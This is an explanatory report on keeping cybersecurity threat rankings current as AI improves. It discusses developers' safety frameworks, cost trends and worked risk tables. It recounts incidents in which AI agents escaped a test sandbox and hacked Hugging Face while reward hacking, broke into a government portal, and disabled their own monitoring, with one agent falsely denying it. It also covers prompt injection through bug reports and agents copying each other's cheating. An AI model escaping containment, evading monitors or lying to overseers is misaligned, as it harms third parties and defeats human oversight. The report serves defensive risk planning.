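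One of several reasons Anthropic (2026) gave was that it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a capability threshold. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because stronger models had appeared by the time the trial ended.

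The same problem arose with the threshold for automated AI research. Two weeks before the new policy, Anthropic (2026) wrote on its policy page that it was becoming harder to rule out that a model had reached this threshold, and that doing so took more subjective judgement than it wanted. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 even though it had concluded the model was below the threshold.

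Anthropic's other main reason was competition. It argued that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace. It also argued that one company couldn't achieve some of the strongest safeguards alone. It had hoped that thresholds would help persuade governments to act, but they had moved slowly, and Anthropic's own uncertainty about whether models had crossed the thresholds weakened the case for action.

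Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has been in force since 8 July and appears to be the latest. As well as setting a schedule, it requires Anthropic to publish an analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed in public. If Anthropic finds that a model used only inside the company poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research, it must publish an analysis within 30 days of that finding.

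These extra updates matter because the information in the latest report can be up to seven months old. A report may describe the company as it was 30 days before publication, and the next one may come six months later. At the pace AISI estimated in February, the length of cyber tasks that models can complete would nearly triple in seven months. The updates should cover the largest jumps in capability, but Anthropic decides what counts as "significantly" more capable.

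The policy still has thresholds, which have been hard to define. Between February and July, Anthropic revised the one for automated AI research twice and the one for new biological and chemical weapons once. A model crosses the research threshold if the rate of AI progress doubles for reasons that plausibly include automation. If progress would have slowed to half its usual speed without AI tools, but the tools kept it at normal speed, they would have doubled the rate. Under the July wording this would not count, because overall progress would not have accelerated. That choice is defensible, since the threshold is meant to detect runaway acceleration, but it would be easier to trust if Anthropic had made it before its models came close to the threshold.

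### Did Anthropic loosen its promises?

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) clearly weakened some of the company's commitments. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund argue that dropping the pause commitment makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. Anthropic also turned its promise to protect models from theft by state-level hackers into a recommendation for the industry. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding anything in return.

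They also give reasons not to exaggerate the loss. Anthropic didn't lower any safeguard already in place, and its old policy had an escape clause in case competitors fell short. The old rules also gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because that could trigger costly safeguards or a pause. A company that can report a high risk without stopping work has less reason to understate it. Williams and Freund were critical at first but later viewed the update more favorably, mainly because the reports cover models used inside the company and explain why it decided to proceed.

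That benefit depends on the reports being honest, but Anthropic writes them, chooses what to redact and judges its own progress. The policy requires outside review only if a model has crossed the automated research threshold and the public report leaves out important information, or if the trust that oversees the company requests it.

Anthropic also removed the policy's references to cyber operations without explaining why. Cyber operations had never been a formal category in the policy, so the change may be smaller than it looks. But it means a security team can't wait for Anthropic to announce a cyber threshold under this policy, and would have to look at test results instead, such as AISI's results for Mythos Preview.

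### A low rating that expires

A developer may rate a risk as low because its model isn't yet capable enough to do the harm. For sabotage by a misaligned model, Anthropic's policy suggests that the case for safety may "rely heavily on capability limitations" while the risk is only just plausible, but that developers will later need evidence about monitoring, access and the model's inclination to deceive. It is hard to know when a model's limitations are no longer enough to justify the low rating.

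A developer could set that point in advance with a calculation like this one, which uses invented numbers. Suppose the developer will accept at most one act of serious sabotage in 50,000 tasks, and thinks its model would attempt sabotage somewhere between once in 10,000 tasks and once in 100.

| Chance that an attempt succeeds | Harm if attempts are rare | Harm if attempts are common | Can the developer call the risk acceptable? |
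|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 in 10 million tasks | 1 in 100,000 tasks | Yes, in both cases |
| 10% | 1 in 100,000 tasks | 1 in 1,000 tasks | Only if it can show that attempts are rare |

The developer doesn't need to know how often the weaker model would make an attempt, because even frequent attempts would almost always fail. For the stronger model, that frequency could determine whether the risk is acceptable. It starts to matter when the chance of success passes 0.2%, because at one attempt per 100 tasks, that chance gives one success per 50,000 tasks. If the developer had written the 0.2% threshold next to its low rating, everyone would know when to review the rating.

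The same applies to an ordinary security team's ratings. If the team rated a threat low because the agent wasn't capable of carrying it out, it should review that rating whenever it installs a more capable agent. A rating that is low because the agent has no access to the server can still be correct for a new model, provided that the model can't gain access on its own.

### Google DeepMind's warning levels and the legal duties

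Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is closer to OpenAI's approach than to Anthropic's. The September 2025 version sets "critical capability levels" for several risks, including cyberattacks. The company also runs early-warning tests, with alert thresholds set below these levels to give it time to respond. For example, if the critical level were a score of 80 and a model could gain up to 15 points between tests, the alert threshold would have to be 65 or lower.

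The drawback is that nobody can be sure how much a model will improve before the next test. Anthropic's original policy required a safety margin large enough to cover a sixfold increase in scale. The company dropped that figure in 2024 because it didn't think the science was advanced enough to set a precise margin. But an imprecise margin is still better than none, especially when the test may understate what the model can do.

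Laws now require some reviews at regular intervals. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to review their safety frameworks at least once a year, and to publish and justify any material change within 30 days. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models used internally, normally every three months. Signatories to the EU's code of practice usually update the safety reports on their most capable models at least every six months, and sooner if something has undermined their reasons for accepting the risk. The code is voluntary, but developers use it to show that they comply with the binding AI Act.

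These rules can require an assessment where a company's own threshold doesn't. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI counts a risk as severe if a single incident could contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The threshold in its Preparedness Framework is thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The Frontier Governance Framework also includes harmful manipulation, which isn't a tracked category in the Preparedness Framework. When OpenAI accepts a risk, it records the foreseeable conditions "under which the justification may no longer hold". These conditions are similar to the 0.2% figure in the example above, but they don't have to be numerical.

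### Is it better to decide in advance?

The best argument for thresholds is that a developer commits itself before it has a valuable product waiting for release. OpenAI had published both conditions for Critical by April 2025, 16 months before it suspected that Astra met one. It couldn't easily have changed them in August without people noticing. Anthropic says its old policy led it to build better filters against requests for help with biological and chemical weapons. These are the companies' own accounts, and the companies might have taken the same steps without a written rule. But public criteria at least let outsiders question their decisions.

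Thresholds also give other people a warning. OpenAI announced its suspicions about Astra 27 days before the release, which gave companies that followed the news time to reconsider threats they had ranked low because carrying them out required an expert. If OpenAI had waited until it was certain, those companies might have had no notice.

However, the warning can only come as early as the tests do. Developers have to choose between quick tests that prove little and careful ones that may be out of date by the time they finish. In 2024, Anthropic extended the interval between its full assessments from three months to six because the shorter one had forced its teams to hurry. It seems reasonable to compromise by running lighter tests during training, then having experts do slower work when a result looks worrying. OpenAI roughly followed this approach when it assessed Astra in August.

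Self-assessment is harder to fix, because the people deciding whether a model is dangerous work for the company that wants to sell it. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, just before the Astra decision, but OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Outsiders can't easily settle such questions from published ratings. In November, OpenAI began letting outside assessors from METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire work inside the company, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They assess alignment, safeguards and monitoring, where outside evidence is scarcest, but they can't stop a release just by disagreeing with it.

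Thresholds seem worth keeping as a prompt to reassess models, even when they are too vague to determine the result. Regular reports are a useful addition because they can cover propensity and safeguards, and because companies must then review their models on schedule even when no test result has caused concern. However, reports are weaker when a company hasn't committed to acting on them, since it can describe a serious risk accurately and carry on as before.

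OpenAI's cyber scale also has no level above Critical. GPT-6.2 Astra took over AISI's hardest network much more cheaply than GPT-6 Astra did, but neither it nor any later model can receive a higher rating. Unless OpenAI adds a level, a security team that waits for that rating to change could miss every further improvement in what attackers can do.

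## Incidents and tests in which the agent itself was the adversary

A capability rating describes what a model can do if it tries. In 2026, several AI agents attacked real systems that nobody had told them to attack, which gives security teams some evidence of how often agents try such attacks. The best-documented of these incidents showed that OpenAI had ranked some of its threats in the wrong order.

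### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could write exploits, using a set of 898 tasks called ExploitGym. It had turned off the safeguards that normally block dangerous cyber work to measure the models' full ability. The agents worked in an isolated environment with no direct internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they escaped and looked for the answers to the test, guessed that Hugging Face might host them, and broke into its systems.

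Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never planned to release, but GPT-5.6 Sol agents also took part. In its technical report, OpenAI says the agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face production servers and took full control of at least one. They obtained passwords and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also used four accounts on other companies' services and gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data or its products, and Scientific American called the disclosed damage limited.

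The attack didn't improve the agents' test scores. Most of the agents already had the answer they needed but expected the grader to also check how they had found it, which OpenAI's version of the grader did not do.

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, before anyone had connected it to OpenAI. OpenAI (2026) announced its role on 21 July and published its full report on 26 August, the same day that the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research published an independent investigation. Redwood Research reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on a message board they had improvised, and that about 700 attacked Hugging Face.

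OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so only a few per cent of them attacked. But if all the attackers used the message board, more than half of its users attacked. Some agents read the board and refused to take part. Of the tasks discussed there, 93% came from a group of 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had solved, and agents that worked for longer were more likely to use the board. The propensity to attack therefore seems to have depended heavily on the situation, which a single figure for the model would hide.

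### What OpenAI had ranked too low

Before the incident, OpenAI focused its monitoring on the internal use of its leading models and on their main training runs, which it "considered the highest-risk workloads" because they could combine capable models with tools and sensitive systems. It did not monitor all training and other model use that involved tools, and the ExploitGym tests went unmonitored.

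The invented figures below illustrate how this reasoning can go wrong. The reasoning is still understandable, since an agent in a sealed environment shouldn't be able to reach anything valuable.

| Workload | Chance of reaching a valuable system | Chance of an attempt, given access | Chance of success, given an attempt | Chance of harm per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent with access to company systems | 100% | 0.1% | 50% | 0.05% |
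| Isolated hacking test, with a model that rarely gets out | 0.1% | 50% | 50% | 0.025% |
| The same test, with a model that gets out more often | 1% | 50% | 50% | 0.25% |

The test is half as risky as the coding agent with the weaker model, but five times as risky with the stronger one. Access depends on what the model can do as well as on the environment, so it would be a mistake to treat it as fixed by the environment. Joshua Saxe, a security specialist who used to work at Meta, told Scientific American that companies had run tests like OpenAI's for years and that the change was in the models' capability. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that AI companies can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their testing environments.

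OpenAI also had three warnings before the attack on Hugging Face. A fourth alert came six days after it:

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | One team saw an agent use the message board, and some forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July outage were not aware of the message board's significance |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, which staff traced to an ExploitGym test | The staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop |
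| 5 July | Agents had taken over an internal service and caused an outage | OpenAI repaired the service and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 19 July | Another alert revealed unusual activity | OpenAI stopped the tests and found the link to Hugging Face the next day |

In a statement about a separate incident, OpenAI said it had historically treated misalignment "largely as a research question" (Engadget, *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*). That may help explain why its staff repaired the service in July without asking whether the agents would do it again.

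OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but the company improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident, so they might be less effective against new kinds of misbehaviour.

In response to the incident, OpenAI introduced the monitoring rules described in the previous section and re-rated the test environment. It now designs its research systems assuming that any one workload, service or computer could be compromised, and puts two independent layers of network isolation around high-risk code. It treats shared services that agents can reach as possible ways out, and applies its strictest rules to Astra and to all cyber work. It reviewed the suspended workloads one by one, and didn't automatically clear cyber tests that it considered lower risk. Astra and similar models must now pass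 an alignment evaluation before anyone inside the company can use them.

Singh (2026), in *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them*, objects to the common description of agents "going rogue" because it obscures OpenAI's responsibility for the conditions that made the breach possible. This correction is useful for ranking threats because a company can change those conditions. It can avoid setting impossible tasks, limit how long agents work on a task and monitor what they do. But a weaker model in the same conditions would probably have done no harm, so the rating has to account for the model's capability too.

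### Misuse by people and unauthorised action by the model

When OpenAI rated Astra Critical, it described two pathways to severe cyber harm. In one, malicious people use the model to write exploits or carry out attacks. In the other, the model takes harmful action that nobody authorised.

Criminal misuse of a model and unauthorised action by the model itself need different safeguards. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests, or restricting who can use it, helps against criminals. These measures do much less against unauthorised action, because the user's request may be harmless. For unauthorised action, OpenAI relies on training the model to stay within its instructions and on monitoring that can stop the model if it goes beyond them.

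Misuse by the public mostly begins when a developer releases a model, but the model can take unauthorised actions as soon as it can use tools, which happens during training. A threat ranking that starts at release would leave out this earlier period, when safeguards may also be weaker. The models that attacked Hugging Face were running without OpenAI's production safeguards, and the company had no plans to release the one that did most of the damage.

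The software company could make the same mistake on a smaller scale. Suppose it gives a new coding agent broad permissions during a month-long trial, to see what the agent can do before approving it. The company should rate the trial separately as a threat, and the trial may be riskier than the agent's later everyday use.

### Other incidents in 2026

An OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website on 19 June after being asked only to research medical spending, whereas the Hugging Face agents had been told to hack something. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another agency. It then broke into a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records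 or personal information, or deleted anything. Like the agents in the ExploitGym tests, it was an internal agent without the usual safeguards.

OpenAI had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past agent runs. It emailed the responsible agency on 10 September, almost 12 weeks after the breach. A security team that waits for such reports before re-rating its agents will be working with old information.

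OpenAI has since begun to publish such cases more regularly. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) covers the first reports under the company's new disclosure framework. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026), published in October, describes further cases involving financial, medical and government data. OpenAI rated two of these critical but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened.

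In two later cases, agents doing routine coding jobs in October took ordinary instructions as permission to weaken the systems that monitored them, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). One then falsely denied having done so. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) identifies the models as GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, and says Astra made the false denial. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not consider these cases among its most severe. OpenAI suggested that the agents might just have been too persistent, but said it had no "satisfying explanation" yet.

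When an agent switches off monitoring, its motive matters less to a threat ranking than the effect on other ratings. If a team rated several threats as low because monitoring would catch them, all those ratings are now too low.

Other developers have had similar problems. Anthropic found that its models had also breached real systems during testing, according to Axios. Meta disclosed that a model it was developing had hacked another organisation's system after an outside testing company made a configuration mistake, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), a news report reprinted by Rep. Lieu's office. In May, METR documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Four developers, including Google, gave METR access to their most capable internal models for that report, according to The Decoder.

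These counts show that the threat is real, but they can't be used to compare companies. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 24 cases from public sources, 21 of which come from Anthropic's own reports on its models, perhaps only because Anthropic publishes more. The lists also omit how many tasks the agents completed without incident, so a team can't use them to calculate an incident rate for its ranking.

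### Are more capable models more inclined to misbehave?

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test to measure this. It took the hardest ExploitGym tasks and added honeypots, which are decoy targets that an agent might attack instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without production safeguards, attacked the decoys in 56% of tests. GPT-6 Astra never did, and it still solved some of the tasks legitimately. Astra is much better than Sol at attacking systems, so the more capable model misbehaved less often in this test.

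Astra's result should be read with some caution. An agent that made no attempts in 100 runs could still have a true rate of about 3%. OpenAI also modelled the test on an incident it had just studied closely, and it was training its models at the time to avoid that kind of behaviour. Astra's attempted attacks on open-source maintainers and the October monitoring case suggest that it may be less reliable in situations that look different from the test.

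OpenAI found a smaller improvement in a broader comparison. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of its internal coding tasks, it flagged serious misbehaviour about half as often for Astra as for Sol. This result is probably closer to what an ordinary company would see. But OpenAI found that Astra was less likely to include incriminating information in its written reasoning. OpenAI's monitors read that reasoning, so they might have missed more of Astra's misbehaviour than of Sol's.

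Even if attempts did fall by half, the effect on risk would depend on the threat. Sol could already delete files it had permission to delete, so half as many attempts would mean about half the risk of that harm. But Sol never took over a well-defended network in AISI's hardest test, while Astra did so in every completed run. Halving the attempts would not offset such a large increase in the chance of success. Replacing Sol with Astra could therefore move file deletion down the company's ranking and network takeover up.

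Propensity also depends on the software and instructions around the model. In early experiments on ExploitGym, OpenAI found that its standard production setup could make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack systems outside its task. If the honeypot results fell by the same factor, Sol's 56% would become about 0.5%. A company that replaces the developer's instructions with its own might lose some of that protection, so it can't assume a published propensity figure applies to its agent.

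### Cheating that spreads between agents

Testing one agent at a time can also give a false picture of how a group will behave. OpenAI identified reward hacking, or scoring well on a task in a way its designers didn't intend, as a main cause of the Hugging Face incident. The agents shared passwords and methods on the message board, and some dropped their own tasks to help the group.

Training may have encouraged both behaviours. OpenAI reviewed training runs that contributed to the main model and found that complex cheating and unauthorised sharing of data between agents became more common as training went on. Some of the cheating had earned the agents a reward.

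To illustrate with invented rates, suppose a company runs 20 agents that can see each other's work, and each has a 2% chance of starting to cheat on its own. There is a 33% chance that at least one does. If 40% of the other 19 then copy it, about eight more will cheat. A team that expected 2% of its agents to cheat would have planned for fewer than one cheater.

Cheating on a task is usually much less serious than attacking another company, but agents can also pick up dangerous goals from one another. During the Hugging Face incident, one agent recognised that an action would be unauthorised but took it after another agent told it to. Teams that let agents communicate should therefore test them as a group.

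### Treating the model as an insider

A team can plan for this threat without knowing why an agent misbehaves, by treating an advanced model like a powerful insider who might make mistakes or be compromised. The model should also be easy to stop, and OpenAI is developing tools that would let its staff halt tests quickly.

Companies limit what each employee can reach and require a second person to approve large payments, even though they don't usually assume that their employees are criminals. The same approach to an agent rates the threat by the damage the agent could do with the access it has. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI took a similar position and began designing its systems for workloads that might already be compromised. Its technical report also recommends familiar measures against human intruders, such as giving each account only the permissions it needs.

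The comparison with human insiders has limits. An employee risks losing a job or going to prison, and neither deters an agent. Copies of one model also lack the differences in character found among employees, so they may all fail in the same situation. On the other hand, a company can test an agent thousands of times before giving it access and record everything it does afterwards. Treating agents as insiders is therefore a good guide to limiting their access, but the likelihood of an attack by a human insider gives a team little basis for estimating the likelihood of one by an agent.

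### The agent or an outsider who manipulates it?

The insider view covers both an agent that misbehaves on its own and one that follows an outsider's hidden instructions. A ranking should still list them separately, because estimating how often each happens takes different evidence. An agent's count of misbehavior on its own depends on how many tasks it does and how often it oversteps. For hidden instructions, the evidence needed is how much hostile material reaches the agent and how often the agent obeys it.

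In the software company's original table, the risk from opportunists hiding instructions in a bug report was $20,000 a year. An incident in which the agent caused damage on its own would cost $500,000, so that threat would rank higher if the chance of such an incident exceeded 4% a year. If the agent does 20,000 tasks a year, that is roughly one harmful incident per 500,000 tasks.

It would be very hard to show that an agent's rate is below that level. As a rule of thumb, ruling out a rate of one in *n* with 95% confidence takes about 3*n* tasks without an incident. The company would need 1.5 million such tasks, or 75 years of its own use. Even if a developer tested the agent on 54,000 tasks and found no harmful incidents, the true rate could be as high as one in 18,000, or about one incident a year at this company.

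Manipulation is much easier to test, because the team can write hostile bug reports itself. If the team expects 20 real ones a year, the table's 10% chance of harm means roughly one in 200 succeeds. About 600 test reports without a failure would suggest that the true rate is lower than that. Real attackers might write more effective reports, so the result could be too optimistic. OpenAI says Astra resists such attacks significantly better than Sol, which is a reason to repeat the test after changing models.

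An outside attacker should rank higher if the agent reads public material unattended, or if attacks often succeed in tests or already appear in the company's logs. The agent itself should rank higher if it has overstepped its permissions in those logs, or if developers report serious incidents in similar setups with all safeguards running. Other reasons to rank the agent higher are hard tasks with no acceptable way to give up and groups of agents that share messages.

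On present evidence, the software company should probably rank outside attackers above the agent itself as a threat in everyday use. Its agent reads bug reports from strangers, and the most serious break-ins described above involved agents running without the usual safeguards. The ranking could easily reverse while the company tests a new model, if it relaxes those safeguards and keeps the agent away from public bug reports.

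## How to keep a threat ranking current

The software company's threat ranking can go out of date when the company installs a new model, when criminals get hold of a better one, or when an attack becomes cheaper. Re-rating every threat after every piece of AI news would take too long, so a team can work out in advance which ratings depend on what attackers or agents can do, and what would change those ratings.

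### A procedure in six steps

1. Write down the attacker behind each rating: what they can do, which AI models they can use, how much they can spend and what access they start with. For the company's own agent, write down the model, its permissions and how often the team thinks it oversteps them.
2. Mark every rating that is low because the attack takes rare skill, a lot of time or a lot of money, or because the agent isn't capable of doing the harm.
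3. Score the marked threats at three levels of capability: what likely attackers can use today, the next level the team expects, and an upper level at which lack of skill no longer stops anyone.
4. Name the event that would move each marked rating.
5. Give each rating an owner and an expiry date.
6. When the event happens or the date arrives, score the threat again. Record the old rating, the new one and the reason for any change.

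*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Murray, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop of risk experts to describe a similar record. For each figure in a risk model, it would list the assumptions, the evidence for them and the team's confidence in them. When new information arrives, the team could look up which assumptions it undermines.

At each level of capability, the team should raise the chance of success for all the steps that depend on skill, not just one. AI abilities tend to improve together, so a model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at avoiding detection. If an attack has two such steps and the chance of each rises from 20% to 40%, the overall chance rises from 4% to 16%. A team that updated only one step would get 8%.

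NIST suggests that organisations reconsider the purpose, scope and assumptions of an assessment after a significant change, and otherwise update only the factors that have changed. A new model behind the coding agent probably requires the full review, but after a price cut organisations only need to re-estimate how often people attempt an attack and how often they succeed.

An expiry date does little if nothing happens when it passes. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, recommends flagging or downgrading a certification after a material change until someone has reviewed it. Similarly, a security team could replace any expired rating with the next level's score. The threat might then move up the ranking, which would give its owner a reason to review it.

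### Which events should trigger a re-rating

The rules in the last column are examples, and each team would have to set its own.

| Trigger | Ratings to reopen | Example of a rule |
|---|---|---|
| A new model or tool permission for the company's agent | Anything the agent could do on its own or under an outsider's control | Re-rate before the change goes live |
| A test result | Attacks that used to need an expert | A model takes over a hardened network while people are defending it |
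| An incident | Threats that use the same route or the same kind of agent | An agent with similar permissions attacks a real system |
| A fall in cost | Attacks that cost too much to try on a small company | One attempt costs less than $50 |
| A change in propensity | Unauthorised action by the agent | The agent oversteps twice as often in the company's logs |
| The release of an open-weight model | Attacks that a developer's safeguards had made harder | A downloadable model matches the cyber test scores of a restricted one |

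It is hard to decide how large a change should count. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that there is no consensus on how much more capable a model must become before it needs a new certification. For a threat ranking, a sensible threshold is the smallest change that would lead the company to act differently. The worked example below calculates this threshold.

An incident can matter to a company even if it has no AI agents. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, lists a report on three events in October 2026 in *Our latest work*. AI agents that another organisation was evaluating probed Epoch's website and impersonated staff, but accessed no private data. Any company with a public website could add "someone else's agent attacks us" to its ranking.

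Open-weight releases are easier to plan for because they tend to follow the leading models. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* estimates that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card trail the leading models by a year or less. That estimate comes from general tests. On cyber tests, AISI found a gap of six to ten months in 2025. When a restricted model first shows a dangerous ability, the team can therefore enter a provisional date for when anyone might have it.

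Attackers' use of AI can also change within months. Anthropic studied 832 accounts involved in AI-enabled cyber activity and rated the risk each one posed. The share rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in one six-month period to 56% in the next. Some of that rise could reflect changes in which accounts Anthropic detected, but the rise is still a reason to update the description of the attacker more than once a year.

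### Reasons to lower a rating

Ratings also sometimes need lowering, or the top of the ranking will fill up with threats that are no longer urgent. The clearest reason to lower a rating is a new control that closes the route to harm. For example, Van hamme and colleagues gave an agent read-only access to a database, which cut the risk of it accidentally corrupting booking records from 6 to 3.

A control that closes only one of several routes may not justify lowering a threat's score. The same researchers ran the agent's commands in a container without network access, but the risk that a customer would steal other customers' data stayed at 9 because the agent could still send the data by email or hide it in a link.

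Better defensive AI could be another reason to lower a rating. *Certifying Ghosts* cites controlled contests in which AI defenders succeeded more often at patching than AI attackers did at breaking in. But those defenders and some of the attackers the paper describes belong to the same family of tools, from the company Alias Robotics, so a team should wait for results on systems like its own.

Murray and colleagues argue that if a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and real losses don't change, someone should review the model. A security team could do the same with its own forecasts, as long as it would have noticed any attacks that happened. But a year without an attack is weak evidence about a threat that the team expected only once in 50 years.

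### How fast attacks may become cheaper

A gradual fall in cost is easy to miss because there may be no single event to react to. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate for Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls by about 47% a quarter, or about 3.6-fold in six months and 13-fold in a year. If the $168 median cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's attack on AISI's hardest network fell at that rate, it would be about $47 in six months and $13 in a year.

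Costs fall fastest for new abilities. Roodman and Bye put the rate at 75-fold a year when a model first reaches a score, slowing to 4.7-fold two years later. A team can use these rates to choose an expiry date:

months until an attacker can afford it = 12 × ln(cost today ÷ attacker's budget) ÷ ln(yearly fall in cost)

For example, a team might estimate that breaking into its network would take 20 runs, costing $3,360, and that amateurs have only $1,000 to spend. Amateurs could then afford the attack in just under six months at the average rate, about three and a half months at the fastest, and about nine at the slowest. An expiry date three months away would be early enough in all three cases.

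Attack costs may not fall at these rates, though. The five benchmarks cover only mathematics, science and games of skill, and even among these the yearly fall ranged from 7-fold for some games to 19-fold for some mathematics. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier research that found a yearly fall of 24.5-fold on one set of mathematics problems and only 3.2-fold on another.

A model can also score well on benchmarks and still fall short on real work. When Epoch tried six models on its own staff's tasks in November 2026, none met its standard for an employee, including the two that led its capability index. One reader of Roodman and Bye's article commented that real work also requires retries, checking and human approval, whose costs probably fall more slowly. Attackers may have an advantage because they can often check an exploit just by running it.

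Xiao, Killian and colleagues measured the cost of attacks more directly, using smart contracts (programs that hold and move money on a blockchain). Across four generations of Claude models, the median number of tokens needed for a successful exploit fell by 70%. They calculated that an attacker could get about 3.4 times as many exploits for the same computing budget as six months earlier. This is close to Epoch's 3.6, but it reflects only more efficient token use. If tokens also became cheaper, attack costs would fall faster.

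The same project shows why a modest fall in cost could sharply increase the number of attempts. The researchers had GPT-5 examine 2,849 recent contracts in a simulation. It found two new flaws at a cost of $1,738 each, and the average exploit earned $1,847, for a profit of $109. If the cost fell 3.6-fold, the profit would rise to about $1,364, more than 12 times as much. These figures are very rough because they rest on only two successes, but they suggest that a team should watch for the point at which an attack becomes profitable.

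For other attacks, AI may be a small part of the total cost. If a break-in costs $1,000 and AI accounts for $168 of that, a 3.6-fold fall in the cost of AI reduces the total by only 12%.

### Four threats at three levels of capability

Here is how the procedure might work for the software company. All the figures are invented, as are the owners and dates.

| Threat | What the rating depends on | Trigger | Owner and expiry |
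|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked credentials: an attacker logs in with a developer's password | How often passwords leak | A rise in leaked passwords | IT manager, 12 months |
| Manipulation: a stranger's bug report misleads the coding agent | The agent's resistance and permissions | A new model or tool, or more than 1 in 200 hostile test reports succeeding | Head of engineering, 6 months |
| Expert exploit: an attacker uses a secret flaw in the build server | Attackers' skill | A freely available model that can do the expert's work | Security lead, 3 months |
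| Unauthorised action: the agent causes damage on its own | The agent's ability, and how rarely it tries | A new model, or more overstepping in the logs | Head of engineering, 3 months |

"Today" means the AI that the company's likely attackers can use now and the model its own agent runs on. At the next level, attackers can download a model about as good as today's restricted ones, and the company has upgraded its agent. At the upper level, lack of skill no longer stops anyone, but monitoring, permissions and backups still work. Each cell gives the yearly chance, the yearly risk and the rank.

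| Threat and loss | Today | Next level | Upper level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked credentials, $100,000 | 30%, $30,000 (1st) | 34%, $34,000 (1st) | 40%, $40,000 (3rd) |
| Manipulation, $200,000 | 10%, $20,000 (2nd) | 12.5%, $25,000 (3rd) | 15%, $30,000 (4th) |
| Expert exploit, $2,000,000 | 0.1%, $2,000 (4th) | 0.5%, $10,000 (4th) | 2.5%, $50,000 (1st) |
| Unauthorised action, $500,000 | 1%, $5,000 (3rd) | 6%, $30,000 (2nd) | 9%, $45,000 (2nd) |

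For the expert exploit, the chance of access is 50% at all three levels. The chance of an attempt is 10% at the first two levels and 20% at the third, while the chance of success rises from 2% to 10% and then 25%. The agent does 20,000 tasks a year and attempts something harmful once in 100,000 tasks. Those attempts succeed 5% of the time at the first level, 30% at the second and 45% at the third.

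The order changes considerably, but a change in rank matters only if the company would act on it. The next table lists one possible control for each threat and the yearly loss that control would prevent.

| Control, yearly cost and reduction in risk | Today | Next level | Upper level | When it is worth buying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical security keys for logins, $8,000, 90% | $27,000 | $30,600 | $36,000 | Now |
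| A person approves anything the agent sends outside the company, $15,000, 80% | $16,000 | $20,000 | $24,000 | Now |
| Build server taken off the public internet, $12,000, 90% | $1,800 | $9,000 | $45,000 | Upper level |
| Narrower permissions for the agent, $20,000, 75% | $3,750 | $22,500 | $33,750 | Next level |

Leaked credentials fall from first place to third, but the security keys are worth buying at every level. The expert exploit stays last at the next level and then moves to first, which changes the decision about the build server. Narrower permissions would also limit what a stranger could make the agent do, so the table somewhat understates their value.

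The same arithmetic gives numerical triggers. If attempts on the build server stay at 10%, moving it becomes worthwhile once the chance of success passes about 13%. If the low cost of an attack doubles the number of attempts, the threshold drops to about 7%. If moving the server would take four months, the company should set its trigger lower still, so that it finishes the move before the chance of success reaches the threshold.

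Narrowing the agent's permissions becomes worthwhile once about 27% of its harmful attempts would succeed. If better training halves the number of attempts, the threshold rises to about 53%, and the control isn't worthwhile at any of the three levels. The decision therefore depends on how often the agent attempts harm. A company this size can't measure that well, so it may have to use the developer's figures and keep checking its own logs.

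### Calendar reviews or event triggers

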